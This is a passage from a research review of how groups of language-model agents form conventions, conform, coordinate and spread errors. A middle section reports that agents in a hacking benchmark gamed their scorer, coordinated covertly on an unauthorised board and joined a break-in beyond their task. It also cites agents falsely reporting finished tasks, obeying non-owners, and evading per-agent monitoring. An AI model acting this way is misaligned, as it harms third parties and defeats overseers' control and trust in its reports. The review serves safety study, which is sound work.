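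With three of the four models, the whole population was using the same letter by round 15 (a round is as many encounters as there are agents). Llama 2, the oldest model, took longer. Populations of 200 also reached agreement.

The theory of such games predicts some agreement. The choice of letter is more surprising. In a version with only the letters Q and M, Llama 3.1 agents with no memory showed no detectable preference, choosing M 50.8 per cent of the time. By their third encounter they chose it 56.3 per cent of the time, and their populations favoured M.

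The preference for M comes from how an agent reacts to failure. After failing with M and then with Q, an agent went back to M 85 per cent of the time, but after failing with Q and then with M, it went back to Q only 45 per cent of the time. An unbiased agent would treat the two letters alike. The individual agent therefore has a bias, but it shows only after the agent has interacted with another. Once M is slightly more common, agents succeed with it more often and keep using it.

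Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2025), in *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems*, recorded how each of four models responds to every possible memory in a two-word game, then used the recorded probabilities to simulate populations without calling the models again. The simulations closely matched populations of live models. Across eleven word pairs, interaction could strengthen an individual preference, reverse it, or create one where none existed. A single Llama agent prefers "straight" to "gay", but groups of six or more settle on "gay". With "her" and "his", single agents of all four models behave almost identically, yet Qwen and Phi populations settle on "her", while GPT-4o and Llama populations settle on "his".

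The size of the group also affects what it chooses. As GPT-4o populations grew, the share of runs in which they chose "African" over "White" rose from 63 to 100 per cent. Chance events early in a run can decide the outcome in a small group, but they cancel out as the group grows.

This comes close to what Bedau means by weak emergence. Testing an agent with an empty memory reveals nothing. Even after testing it with every possible memory, which reveals all there is to know about the agent, someone still has to work out which memories the group will produce. For very large populations, Flint and colleagues can work this out with equations instead of a simulation.

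#### Do the models just know the game?

In *Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage*, Barrie and Törnberg (2025) doubt that anything emerged. They showed the rules of the game to fourteen models, ten times each, and asked what the set-up reminded them of. Most models recognised a coordination game and knew that the best move after a success is to repeat it. Fewer could predict that the players would converge. The agents may therefore be repeating research from their training data. Barrie and Törnberg also object that the simulation itself makes a matched name more likely to succeed again, so agreement is trivial.

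Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli answered in *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"* (2025). When they asked the models how many players there were, every answer was two. Sticking to the first successful name is the right strategy for two players, but in a population it would prevent agreement, because different pairs would stick to different names. Knowledge of the game also doesn't explain why one model's populations prefer a letter that another model's populations avoid, or why some Llama 3.1 populations abandoned a name they had all agreed on.

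The objection weakens the claim that reaching agreement is a discovery about language models, since each agent already tends to repeat what worked. It hardly affects the evidence for collective bias, because no model could have learned from a published study to prefer M after one particular sequence of failures.

#### How a few agents change everyone's habit

Flint Ashery and colleagues also tested how easily a minority can overturn a settled name. They started with a population in which every agent used the same name, then added committed agents that always used the other one. Ordinary agents failed to match when they met committed agents, and agents tend to switch names after a failure. When the number of committed agents passed a threshold, the whole population switched to the other name.

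The share of agents needed to dislodge a name could be as low as 2 per cent with Llama 3, which is one agent in a population of 48, and as high as 67 per cent with Llama 2. In similar experiments with people, it was about 25 per cent. A name that the population would have chosen anyway takes more agents to dislodge than one it would have avoided.

In these experiments any agent could meet any other, which is rare in a real pipeline. *Network topology shapes consensus and vulnerability in LLM populations* (Passaro, Flint and colleagues, 2026) tests networks where each agent meets only its neighbours, using 10,000 simulated agents and recorded responses from the same four models. On the most uneven network, where a few agents have many links and most have few, the median share of committed agents needed was 16 per cent when they were scattered at random. It was 35 per cent when they had the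 fewest links and 3 per cent when they had the most. An orchestrator also has many links, so the result is a reason to check its behaviour more carefully than that of a specialist with few links, although a naming game is very different from a working pipeline.

### The Hugging Face break-in

In July 2026, OpenAI tested models on ExploitGym, a benchmark of hacking tasks, by launching tens of thousands of agents, each meant to work in isolation. About 1,200 of them found an unauthorised message board and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 went on to join a break-in at Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. The fullest independent account of what the agents told one another and why they joined is METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). METR, which evaluates AI models, and a colleague from Redwood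 Research spent six days at OpenAI and worked from about 1,300 transcripts. About 95 per cent of the agents ran a research model that OpenAI never meant to release, and the rest ran GPT-5.6 Sol.

The trouble began with the estimated 30 to 40 per cent of programs in ExploitGym that can't be broken in the way the task demands. Agents given these programs looked for a way to fool the automatic scorer. Hundreds of them had concluded from the same source, the paper that describes the benchmark, that the scorer would read their transcripts to check whether they had reached the answer honestly. They spent days trying to get round this check, which OpenAI's version didn't have.

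#### What they said to one another

Three hours after the first message, 53 agents had posted 1,188 times. They began with questions and requests for help, and later mostly shared findings and ideas for cheating. One agent with a large remaining budget became a coordinator, and while active it sent about a tenth of the assignments on the board. METR sampled 30 agents at random and found that nine had received work that could be traced to the coordinator's orders.

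The agents also developed customs. They used words such as HOLD and VETO to keep out of one another's way, with mixed success. One agent announced a veto period of about forty seconds before a risky step and went ahead when nobody objected. The personal mailbox began as a shared tendency and then spread by copying, much like a name in the naming game. One agent set up a mailbox on 9 July, but nobody used it. Another agent had the same idea about five hours later, apparently independently. Another inbox appeared eight hours after that, and within minutes a different agent had looked at it and copied the pattern.

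#### Why they joined

METR had an AI model classify the apparent reasons of 100 agents that joined the attack in its busiest hour. An agent could have more than one reason.

| Apparent reason for joining | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| Solutions, or records of other agents' attempts | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
| Opportunistic exploration | 44 |
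| An assignment from another agent, or division of labour | 25 |
| Resetting the program they had to break | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

The agents generally understood that the attack was outside their task. One reasoned that it was "outside intended scope. However task impossible, peers doing it." A few held back. One recognised the activity as malicious and stayed out. Another vetoed a plan to email a researcher for access to data because it considered this social engineering, and the agent that had proposed the email obeyed. METR found three to six agents that considered alerting a human, but none that did.

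All three explanations apply here. Agents mostly found the board while already looking for a way round their task, so the wish to cheat came first. The attack then spread. It drew in over 90 per cent of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours beforehand, most of them after one agent had shown that a way in existed. Some of the behaviour also needed a group. Agents with little left to lose ran experiments likely to ruin their own task so that others could learn from the result, sometimes under pressure from agents acting as recruiters. An agent working alone could gain nothing from doing this. METR believes the group reached several goals that even a long-running single agent of similar ability would probably not have reached.

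It is harder to tell how much the example of other agents contributed. METR studied only agents that had used the board, so there is no comparison with agents that had equally hopeless tasks but never found it. Anderson points out that the agents that found it were already misbehaving to some degree and may have been especially open to a justification. Training may also explain some of the deference. According to Anderson, OpenAI believes it taught agents to defer to others by training them to work under an orchestrator. If so, each agent was already disposed to obey, and the board gave it access to others it could defer to.

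The counts are rough. The transcripts were so long that METR had GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models under investigation, read most of them. It made mistakes and often adopted the viewpoint of the agent whose transcript it was reading, which could make the agents look kinder and better organised than they were.

Anderson recounts another such case from 2026. The UK AI Security Institute reported in August that copies of Mythos 5 had used public code repositories to coordinate across separate test runs.

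Both incidents happened during tests of hacking ability. *Agents of Chaos* (2026) describes agents in a setting closer to an office, with email, lasting memory, a chat server and control of their own files. Twenty AI researchers interacted with them for two weeks, some kindly and some with hostile intent. In several of the study's eleven cases, an agent reported that a task was finished when the state of the system showed otherwise. Agents also obeyed people who weren't their owners and gave away sensitive information. These failures can happen with a single agent, but agents also passed unsafe practices to one another, which is another case of spread. The study shows that these things happen with realistic tools, but it can't show how often because it is exploratory and its cases were selected.

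### Does safety add up?

Anderson, who works at the Cooperative AI Foundation, concludes from the incidents of 2025 and 2026 that safety properties often fail to compose. A property composes if a group has it whenever all its members do. Corrigibility, the readiness to accept correction or shutdown, may not compose. Anderson cites a proof of concept by Agrawal, Ebadian and Hammond in which individually corrigible agents are collectively incorrigible. Anderson also cites Makins and colleagues, who found that monitoring each agent's transcript separately fails when someone has split a harmful task among several agents, as the hackers did in the espionage campaign.

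In the most direct comparison, Shen and colleagues found, according to Anderson's summary, that organisations of AI agents often behave more unethically than the same underlying model does as a single agent. Anderson suggests that such a result could mean either that contact with the group makes each agent worse or that the organisation as a whole is worse than any of its members. The difference matters for supervising a pipeline. A monitor that reads individual transcripts could detect agents that have each become worse, but it may find nothing wrong if the harm comes from how the agents' actions combine.

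An experiment on conformity shows how a group can end up in a state that its members would not choose. De Marzo, Bellina and colleagues (2026), in *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies*, had 50 agents choose between two opinions. They repeatedly picked one agent, showed it what all the others currently thought and asked for its view. No agent remembered earlier turns. Across nine models and a hundred pairs of opinions, one equation described the answers well:

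*P*(*m*) = ½ {tanh[β(*m* + *h*)] + 1}

Here *P* is the probability that the agent picks the first opinion, and *m* is the share of agents that hold it minus the share that hold the second. The number *h* is the model's own bias towards the first opinion, β is how strongly the model follows the majority, and the function tanh rises smoothly from −1 to 1. Suppose β is 2 and *h* is 0.1. In an evenly divided group, the agent picks the first opinion 60 per cent of the time. If 95 per cent of the group hold the second opinion, *m* is −0.9 and the agent picks the first only 4 per cent of the time, so the group keeps its large majority for the second opinion even though every agent is biased towards the first.

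A group of agents can also keep an opinion after the agents that caused it have left. De Marzo and colleagues added 35 stubborn agents to a group of 50 that had settled on one side of a question about gender classification. The group changed its opinion and kept the new one after the stubborn agents left. When the question was renewable energy versus fossil fuels, where the model's own leaning was much stronger, even 225 stubborn agents had no lasting effect. Groups could get stuck in an opinion this way on more than 60 per cent of the opinion pairs tested with Gemma 3 27B and about 30 per cent of those tested with ChatGPT.

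De Marzo and colleagues call the trapped state "misaligned" only because the group holds the opposite opinion to the one it reaches from an even start. No agent in the experiment did anything harmful. They measured conformity by questioning one agent at a time, so the conformity itself is not emergent. Interaction makes the group's opinion persist, even though the individual agents have no memory. A safety test that shows agents no majority measures their own bias (*h*) but misses their tendency to conform (β).

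Anderson acknowledges that OpenAI had deliberately switched off its monitoring for the tests that led to the break-in and used models with weakened refusals, and that it isn't clear how much alignment training those models had received. It is also unknown how strongly ideas spread between agents. A 2026 study by Papadopoulos and colleagues found the risk easy to reduce at present, but Anderson suspects that the ideas most likely to spread in a real group are hard to reproduce in a simulation. Anderson also predicts that rogue groups will tend to have more ambitious goals than single agents, because agents with ambitious goals need the most help. The evidence for this is mixed at best, since the OpenAI agents broke into another company only to pass a test.

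Interaction between agents can correct a bad tendency as well as bring it out. Kim and colleagues found that groups with a checker made fewer factual errors than single agents, and on the message board one agent's veto stopped another's plan.

Anderson's more practical recommendation is to monitor a group with a different model from those in it, ideally from another developer's family, because similar models can fail in the same way. Training is harder to get right, because agents that readily cooperate may collude, while agents trained to stick to their own task whatever the group wants may fight over a shared machine, as the three with incompatible orders did.

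## How can coordination between agents be measured?

A measure of coordination has to distinguish agents that respond to one another from agents that are merely similar. For example, when eighteen of thirty agents picked the same branch name, they had hardly influenced one another. Some researchers look for patterns in records of a group's behavior, usually using information theory. Others change something about the group and then rerun it.

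### Bits, redundancy and synergy

Mutual information is how much knowing one variable reduces uncertainty about another. Its unit is the bit, the uncertainty in one toss of a fair coin. In symbols, *I*(*X*;*Y*) = *H*(*Y*) − *H*(*Y*|*X*), where *H*(*Y*) is the uncertainty about *Y* and *H*(*Y*|*X*) is the uncertainty that remains once *X* is known.

Suppose two people each toss a fair coin, and a lamp lights only if the coins differ (a rule called "exclusive or"). Seeing one coin leaves the odds on the lamp even, so each coin alone carries zero bits about the lamp's state, but the two together determine it and so carry one bit. Information that sources carry only jointly is called synergy, and here the synergy is one bit. The opposite case is redundancy, as when two people read the lamp's state from the same dial. Each has the full bit, so the second person adds no information.

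Partial information decomposition splits what two sources say about an outcome into four parts:

*I*(*X*₁,*X*₂;*Y*) = redundancy + unique to *X*₁ + unique to *X*₂ + synergy

There are four unknowns but only three known quantities (the information each source carries alone and the information both carry together), so somebody has to choose a definition for one of the unknowns, and the choice can change the answer. If the lamp lights only when both coins show heads, each coin alone carries 0.311 bits about the lamp and the two together carry 0.811. A common rule sets redundancy equal to the smaller of the two individual amounts, which leaves 0.5 bits of synergy. *Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition* (Riedl and Rosas, 2026) works through the same case with a definition borrowed from data privacy. It defines synergy as the most that anyone could disclose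 about the lamp without revealing anything about either coin, which is 0.311 bits. For exclusive or, both definitions give one bit of synergy.

Riedl and Rosas propose that researchers call a system's behaviour emergent only if it carries synergistic information about an outcome that matters for the task. This makes the term testable, but very simple systems would also qualify. For example, if a lamp lights only when two fair coins match, predicting whether it lights requires seeing both coins, because one alone gives no information.

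### A guessing game for ten agents

Riedl applied these ideas to groups of language-model agents in a study first published in October 2025 and later revised. In each round of a guessing game, every agent picks a whole number from 0 to 50, and the group wins when the numbers add up to a hidden target. The agents can't exchange messages, see one another's guesses or learn the group's size. After each round, they all get the same feedback, "too high" or "too low".

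The game is hard for agents that act alike. If the target is 243 and ten agents always make identical guesses, their total can be 240 or 250 but never 243. They can win if seven guess 24 and three guess 25, but nobody can assign those roles. In early trials with 3 to 15 agents, each extra member lowered the odds of success by about 8 per cent.

For the main experiment, Riedl ran 600 groups of ten GPT-4.1 agents, 200 with each of three prompts. The plain prompt explained the game and recommended binary search, starting from the midpoint of the remaining range. The persona prompt also gave each agent a character, such as a Serbian quantum engineer who likes classical music. The third prompt kept the personas and added instructions to think about what others might guess and to adapt guesses "to complement the group". Riedl calls it the theory-of-mind prompt, after the psychological term for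 reasoning about other minds. Because of these instructions, any coordination in those groups was at least partly what the agents had been asked to do.

### Three scores and two shuffles

The practical criterion compares the group with its members. Let *V* be the group's error (its total minus the target) and *X*ₖ agent *k*'s guess, measured from an equal share of the target. The score is

*S* = *I*(*V* now; *V* next) − Σₖ *I*(*X*ₖ now; *V* next)

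One measure of coordination is how well the group's current error predicts its next error, minus the sum of how well each agent's guess predicts that next error. A positive score suggests that the group as a whole carries information that the agents don't carry individually.

The second score, pairwise synergy, is the part of two agents' joint next move that can be predicted only from both of their current guesses together. It doesn't need a group signal. Riedl takes the median across all pairs, of which a group of ten has 45. Using pairs keeps the calculation manageable, since a full decomposition becomes intractable with six or more sources, but it misses any synergy that needs three or more agents.

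The triplet test partly fills this gap. *I*₃ measures how well three agents' guesses together predict the next group error, and *G*₃ is *I*₃ minus the same measure for the best pair among them. If *I*₃ is high and *G*₃ is zero, the three guesses predict the error well, but the third agent adds nothing to what the best pair already predicts.

All these scores need a baseline, because chance patterns in a short record look like information. Riedl made baselines by shuffling the record of each game, a table with a row for each round and a column for each agent. The row shuffle swaps the guesses within each round among the agents. This keeps the group's total for the round the same, but no agent keeps a consistent role. If a score falls after this shuffle, it must have depended on which agent made which guess.

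The column shuffle disturbs the order in time, and the paper describes it in two ways. According to the main text, it preserves each agent's own dynamics but breaks the alignment between agents. According to the appendix, it reorders blocks of two rounds for all agents together, which preserves the alignment within each round. The corrected scores use the block version, which detects order in time well but can't, on its own, distinguish agents that respond to one another from agents whose habits all change as the game goes on.

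### What the groups did

Success rates did not differ significantly between the three prompts. The scores did differ, but they didn't all favour the same groups.

| Measure | Plain | Persona | Theory of mind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Practical criterion above baseline | p = 1.5 × 10⁻¹⁶ | p = 6.6 × 10⁻⁷ | p = 0.02 |
| Groups with significant pairwise synergy | 37% | 44% | 18% |
| *I*₃ above baseline | p = 0.974 | p = 0.846 | p = 3.5 × 10⁻¹⁴ |
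| *G*₃ | Slightly positive (p = 0.026) | About zero | About zero |

The theory-of-mind groups had the weakest evidence of synergy on both measures. They stood out on *I*₃ because their guesses were tied to where the group was heading. Since *G*₃ was about zero, this link came from pairwise alignment, and triplets added almost nothing. Riedl attributes this to the agents seeing only the shared feedback, so they align with the group's total and cannot form special links with particular partners.

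Agents also settled into roles, some consistently guessing high and others low. This happened in more groups when agents had personas, and in still more with the theory-of-mind prompt. Which personas a group had made no detectable difference.

Synergy and redundancy predicted whether a group would win only in combination (interaction β = 0.24, p = 0.014). Riedl takes this to mean that a group needs both a shared aim and different contributions, which is also a common finding about human teams. The analysis used only the first ten rounds, because losing groups play for longer and have more time to develop patterns. About 23 per cent of the games had ended by then, and Riedl reweighted the rest to compensate. A further analysis tested whether the theory-of-mind prompt raised success by raising synergy, but the result was just short of statistical significance (p = 0.053).

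Four other models, tested with 100 groups for each prompt, gave mixed results. Groups of the small Llama 3.1 8B won at most 14 per cent of games and mostly swung between too high and too low. Qwen3 groups with personas won 71 per cent but showed no significant *I*₃, so a group can do well without the stability that distinguished the theory-of-mind groups. Qwen3 agents also got stuck reasoning in circles about what the others might be doing, until Riedl told them to repeat their last guess if they re-evaluated it more than once.

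### How far to trust the scores

When the 600 groups were tested individually on the practical criterion, only about 3.5 per cent passed the 0.05 level, compared with the 5 per cent or so expected by chance. The evidence comes from combining the groups with Fisher's method, which sums the logarithms of their p-values. If hundreds of groups each lean slightly in the same direction, the combined p-value can be tiny, and here it was below 10⁻¹⁶. The result therefore applies to the whole collection of groups and can't identify any particular group as a team. It also depends heavily on the baseline, because a small error in the baseline, repeated across 600 groups, would produce the same pattern.

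In *Non-Stationarity Breaks Permutation Surrogates in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Papadopoulos and Psannis (2026) show that a shuffled baseline can make unrelated agents appear to influence each other. They studied agents that learn by trial and error, using transfer entropy, a measure related to mutual information that is often used to detect one agent's influence on another. They paired agents from separate runs, so the true influence was zero. With an ordinary shuffle, the test gave false positives for 100 per cent of pairs in one game and 99.95 per cent in another. This happened because all the agents explored less as training went on, and the shuffle removed this shared trend along with any real link. Shuffling only within short blocks of time lowered the false positive rates to 5.25 and 5.50 per cent, close to the intended 5, though it worked less well with four learners in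 a game.

Riedl studied language models and used a different measure, but agents that use binary search also change their behaviour over a game, taking big steps early and small ones later. Riedl was aware of the problem and tried two corrections. One removes linear trends from each agent's guesses, and the other subtracts the behaviour of naive agents that use binary search and ignore everyone else.

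The two corrections can give opposite answers. The main analysis sorts each guess into one of two bins, high or low. When Riedl used three bins and removed trends, pairwise synergy was significant for the plain and persona prompts but not for theory of mind (p = 0.991). With three bins and the naive agents as the baseline, it was significant only for theory of mind (p = 0.025). Riedl considers the second test stricter and attributes the first result to sparse data. Sparse data may be the cause, since two agents' present and next guesses can fall into 16 combinations with two bins and 81 with three, and each game supplies only one observation per round. But because the result reverses with the choice of baseline, it only weakly supports the claim that the theory-of-mind prompt creates synergy. There is stronger evidence that the prompt aligns agents with the group's result.

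The practical criterion can also miss synergy. Rosas and colleagues (2020), who introduced it in *Reconciling emergences*, warned that it can count redundant information as many times as there are agents. Suppose the group's current error provides 0.6 bits of information about its next value, and each of ten agents provides the same 0.1 bit. The formula subtracts that 0.1 bit ten times, giving a score of −0.4. A negative score therefore does not rule out synergy. Sas, Rosas and colleagues (2026) offer a correction for this repeated counting in *Improved estimators of causal emergence for large systems*.

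A positive score can also mislead. Riedl and Rosas caution that if the agents' separate contributions are close to zero, the score reflects only how well the group signal predicts itself. This may well be true of the plain groups. They had the strongest result on the criterion, even though three of their agents together predicted no more about the next error than the shuffled baseline.

Riedl assigned the prompts at random, so the experiment shows that prompts change how a group behaves. It doesn't show which agent influenced which, because a score computed from the order of events can't establish that. Riedl and Rosas warn against treating synergy in observed data as proof of cause. In their reporting checklist, they ask for a second definition of redundancy, more than one time lag, and a check that the software recovers the known answer for cases such as exclusive or (XOR). Riedl acknowledges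 that the results come from a single game, chosen because it rewards complementary guesses.

### People playing the same game

Simpler measures show differences that a success rate does not show. *High Volatility and Action Bias Distinguish LLMs from Humans in Group Coordination* (Maini, Goldstone and Tiganj, 2026) compares games played by four language models in groups of 2 to 17 with earlier data from people. In some games the players learned only the direction of the error, as in Riedl's version, and in others they learned its size.

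People used the extra information well, but most models gained little from it. When a group's total was 100 too high, human groups typically lowered it by about 77, while AI groups lowered it by about 139 on average and overshot. In large groups that knew the size of the error, 19 per cent of people kept the same number for an entire game, which left the others with fewer changes to allow for, but no AI agent did this. Unlike most of the models, people also got faster from one game to the next.

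In small groups that knew only the direction, models that reasoned before answering needed an average of 6.7 to 8.1 rounds, while people needed 9.3. Judged by speed alone, the models would look like the better coordinators. Maini and colleagues did not calculate synergy, so their study does not replicate Riedl's result, but it does show that agents can reach a target without developing the steady roles that people use.

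These measures, like Riedl's, work on numbers, whereas agents in a pipeline mostly exchange text. *Information Dynamics of Language Communication* (2026) estimates synergy and redundancy in text from the probabilities a language model assigns to words. In student essays, two premises shared about five times as much information about a claim when they came from the same essay as the claim as they did when they came from different essays. This shows that the method detects related content, but not that it can detect whether one agent acted on another's message.

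### Changing something and running the group again

Lowe and colleagues (2019), in *On the Pitfalls of Measuring Emergent Communication*, pointed out that a message can carry information about its sender without affecting the receiver. They recommended changing the message and seeing whether the receiver behaves differently.

#### Cutting the link

Abrahamsson, Waseem and colleagues (2026), in *Unprompted coordination through shared memory in LLM agents*, measured coordination in groups of four agents. Two of the agents each held half of a sum or product and could not calculate the other half. All four shared a store for notes, but their instructions described it as a private convenience and did not mention other agents.

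With GPT-6 Astra, both agents submitted the right answer in 49 of 50 runs. When the researchers gave each agent its own store and changed nothing else, the number fell to 0 of 50. A second researcher, who rebuilt the experiment from a written protocol, got 47 and 0. The agents with separate stores kept writing notes and looking for more, so only the shared link was missing. This comparison is much firmer evidence of interdependence than a pattern in a log, and it didn't require choosing bins or defining redundancy.

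An instruction to "check your workspace again before submitting" caused the behaviour. Without it, the number of runs in which any GPT-6 Astra agent read another's note fell from 50 to 1 in both versions of the experiment. Both agents in the pair looked at the store at the start, when it was empty, but without the reminder neither looked again after its partner had written something.

The study also shows that counting interactions can overstate coordination. In one version, GPT-5 nano agents read a value written by another agent in 17 of 50 runs, but none of these runs produced the right joint answer. In 61 of the 76 reads, the agent was looking for a value it had saved itself, under a name such as "calc", that another agent had since overwritten. When only reads of names that the reader hadn't used itself were counted, 2 of the 17 runs remained.

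#### Changing what one agent hears

In *When Is Emergent Consensus Real?*, Yang (2026) told an agent a neighbour's opinion on a scale from 0 to 100 and varied that opinion between trials to see how the agent's own opinion changed. The coupling gain is the number of points the agent's opinion moves for each point the neighbour's moves. It was 0.43 for DeepSeek V4 Pro and 0.15 for Claude Opus 4.8, so when the neighbour's opinion rose by 20 points, DeepSeek's rose by about 9 and Claude's by 3. A number that wasn't attributed to a neighbour had almost the same effect, which suggests that the gain measures how an agent responds to evidence in general, rather than to other agents in particular.

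In written discussions among six agents, groups of Claude and GPT-5.5 converged, although these two models had the lowest gains, meaning they were the least easily influenced when tested in pairs. Groups of the more easily influenced DeepSeek stayed divided. Across sixteen models, convergence was better predicted by how far an agent moved when it faced a whole group's written arguments (r = −0.70 with the final spread of opinion). Testing agents in pairs can therefore give the wrong idea of how they will behave in a larger group, although the opposite ordering of the two measures across models could still be chance (p = 0.07).

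To test whether agreement comes from discussion, Yang also starts groups at different average opinions and compares where they end. Asked what percentage of the Earth's surface is water, Qwen groups ended at about 71 whether they started at 15 or 90. They would have agreed without discussion because each agent already knew the answer. DeepSeek and Gemini groups ended near their starting averages, so their final answers came from averaging one another's views.

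#### Removing an agent

Removing an agent and rerunning the group seems the most direct way to measure that agent's contribution. But the loss from removing one agent can be misleading on its own, as the two coins show. The Shapley value in the last row, a standard game-theory method for sharing credit, averages an agent's contribution over all the smaller groups it could join.

| Information about the lamp | Exclusive or | Two identical sources |
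|---|---|---|
| One source alone | 0 bits | 1 bit |
| Both sources | 1 bit | 1 bit |
| Loss when one of the two is removed | 1 bit | 0 bits |
| Shapley value of each source | 0.5 bits | 0.5 bits |

When two agents supply the same information, removing either one changes nothing, so each looks useless even though the pipeline would fail if it lost both. The Shapley value credits them fairly, but it gives the same scores to an exclusive-or pair, in which neither agent's information is useful without the other's. To tell synergy from redundancy, a tester has to run each agent alone as well as both together.

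The same problem appears with real agents. In *Agents that Matter*, Lu, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested groups on four benchmarks, including Workbench, where two of the agents shared a role. Removing one agent at a time gave most agents an importance score near zero, even though they helped in smaller groups. The scores also depended on how the group was changed. On PlanCraft, in groups with an orchestrator, removing agents concentrated importance on a few of them, mainly the orchestrator, whereas giving one agent a different model spread importance much more evenly. Neither result is an agent's "true" importance, because a group may depend on having an orchestrator without depending on which model fills the role.

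Lu and colleagues also tried to avoid new runs by having a language model predict what would happen if an agent were missing. On PlanCraft, 30 to 52 per cent of the predictions were wrong, mostly because they predicted success where the real group failed. GPT-5.4 was no better at this than GPT-5 mini.

Another drawback of removing an agent is that it changes what every later agent sees. *The Trace Is the State* (2026) analyses this problem mathematically. If the bank takes the analyst out of its line, the writer receives raw figures it doesn't normally handle. A bad report might then mean that the analyst's work was valuable, or only that the writer couldn't cope with unfamiliar input. Altering a single figure in the analyst's message avoids most of this problem, because the writer still receives a familiar kind of input. The bank would also need several unaltered runs for comparison, since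 the same agents can write different reports from the same figures.

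## How does one error spread through a pipeline?

A pipeline can be unreliable even when every stage is reliable. Suppose five stages each work correctly 95 per cent of the time, their failures are independent, and a single failure spoils the result. The pipeline then succeeds about 77 per cent of the time (0.95⁵). With ten stages, the figure drops to about 60 per cent.

Checks can recover most of this loss. If a check after each stage catches and corrects 80 per cent of that stage's errors, the stage's error rate falls from 5 per cent to 1 per cent, and all five stages succeed about 95 per cent of the time (0.99⁵). Reporting the errors without correcting them would leave the success rate unchanged.

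Failures in a pipeline can be connected in two ways. In a cascading failure, later agents accept one agent's error and build on it. In a correlated failure, several agents make the same mistake at once because they share a model, instructions or context. A check at a handoff can stop a cascade, but it won't help with a correlated failure if the checker is prone to the same mistake as the agent it is checking.

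### Agents that are wrong together

Suppose three agents answer the same question and the pipeline takes the majority answer. If each agent is right 95 per cent of the time and their errors are independent, the majority is right 99.3 per cent of the time (0.95³ + 3 × 0.95² × 0.05). If they always err on the same questions, the majority is right 95 per cent of the time, the same as a single agent.

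In a chain, by contrast, shared errors raise the success rate. If five stages each fail on 5 per cent of jobs, the chain succeeds 77 per cent of the time when the failures are independent and 95 per cent when every stage fails on the same jobs. Using one model throughout therefore doesn't necessarily make a chain fail more often, but it makes any reviewer less useful, because the reviewer tends to miss the writer's errors.

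Real agents fall between these extremes. Suppose each of the three voters still errs 5 per cent of the time, but on 3 per cent of questions something misleads them all. The majority is then right 96.9 per cent of the time, and adding voters could not raise that above 97 per cent. *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents* (Li and Hai, 2026) derives a lower limit of this kind on the error rate of majority votes. It also tests how much correlation matters in practice, using 174,384 votes that 28 language models cast on four yes-or-no screening benchmarks. With parameters estimated from half of the items, a statistical model that assumed independent errors accounted for 84.0 per cent of the variation in committees' losses on the other half, compared with 96.7 per cent for one that included the correlations.

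One way to express the loss is as an effective number of voters. If the errors of any two agents have correlation *r*, then *N* agents are worth only

*N*(effective) = *N* / (1 + (*N* − 1)*r*)

independent ones, a formula that *Multi-agent Scaling Across Disjunctive and Compensatory Tasks* (2026) takes from earlier work on voting. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.591 between different models making rough numerical estimates, so thirty of them count as about 1.65. However many more join, the effective number can't exceed 1/*r*, which here is 1.7. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) derives a similar ceiling for panels of AI judges.

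Models from the same family were not detectably more correlated than models from different families. This result weakens the case for Anderson's advice to monitor agents with a model from another developer, but the models were small and the task was estimation, not monitoring.

*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found a similar result with multiple-choice questions. Models that got a question wrong picked the same wrong option 87 per cent of the time on average. A majority vote of fifteen models scored 84.3 per cent, while the best single model scored 90.5 per cent. At least one model answered correctly on 98.4 per cent of the questions, but voting gives no way to tell which one. Part of the shortfall may come from giving weak models an equal vote, but when models make the same errors this often, voting can't cancel them out.

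Voting works better when there are many ways to be wrong. In an open-ended calculation, 40 per cent of the agents might reach the right answer while the rest scatter over dozens of wrong ones, so the right answer still gets the most votes.

### A false claim as an infection

*From Spark to Fire* (Xie, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) uses a model from epidemiology to describe how a mistake passes from one agent to another. The model follows a single false claim, such as the wrong version of a software package. An agent has adopted the claim if its output states or relies on it, but not if the output mentions the claim only to reject it. The model tracks *s*ᵢ(*t*), the probability that agent *i* has adopted the claim by round *t*.

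Two numbers govern the spread. The transmission probability β is the chance that an agent holding the claim passes it to a particular reader in one round. The recovery rate δ is the chance that an agent holding the claim drops it in one round, because it checks a source, corrects itself or forgets. Together they give

*s*ᵢ(*t*+1) = (1 − δ)*s*ᵢ(*t*) + (1 − *s*ᵢ(*t*)) × *f*ᵢ(*t*)

The first term covers an agent that already held the claim and keeps it, and the second an agent that picks it up. The chance of picking it up is

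*f*ᵢ(*t*) = 1 − ∏ⱼ(1 − β*s*ⱼ(*t*))

where *j* runs over the agents whose output agent *i* reads. Each factor is the chance that one of them fails to pass the claim on, so the product is the chance that they all fail. Multiplying assumes that their attempts are independent, which won't be true of agents that conform to a majority.

While the claim is still rare, 1 − *s*ᵢ is close to 1 and *f*ᵢ is close to β times the sum of the neighbours' probabilities. The equations for all the agents then reduce to

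*s*(*t*+1) ≈ [(1 − δ)*I* + β*A*] *s*(*t*)

Here *s* is the list of all the agents' probabilities, *I* is the identity matrix, and *A* is a table with a 1 wherever one agent reads another and a 0 elsewhere. The spectral radius of *A*, written ρ(*A*), is the size of its largest eigenvalue. It shows how fast the number of routes through the network multiplies as the routes get longer. In a network with loops, the claim soon grows by a factor of about 1 − δ + βρ(*A*) per round. It therefore spreads if

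βρ(*A*) > δ

and dies out if δ is larger.

For example, suppose a writer and a reviewer read each other's latest text in every round, with β = 0.3 and δ = 0.4. Their network has a spectral radius of 1, so the growth factor is 0.9. If each agent starts with a 10 per cent chance of holding a false claim, that chance falls to 8.7 per cent after one round and continues towards zero. If an editor joins and exchanges text with both, the spectral radius rises to 2 and the growth factor to 1.2. The same 10 per cent chance then rises to 11.3 per cent after one round and eventually levels off at about 30 per cent. The extra links give the claim more ways to return to an agent that had dropped it, so it persists even though the editor is no more likely than the other two to adopt a false claim it reads.

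### Why the threshold fails for a chain

The bank's line of researcher, analyst, writer and reviewer has no loops, so no route through it is longer than three steps and its spectral radius is zero. The condition for growth becomes 0 > δ, which is never true. Taken literally, this would mean that errors can't spread along a chain at all.

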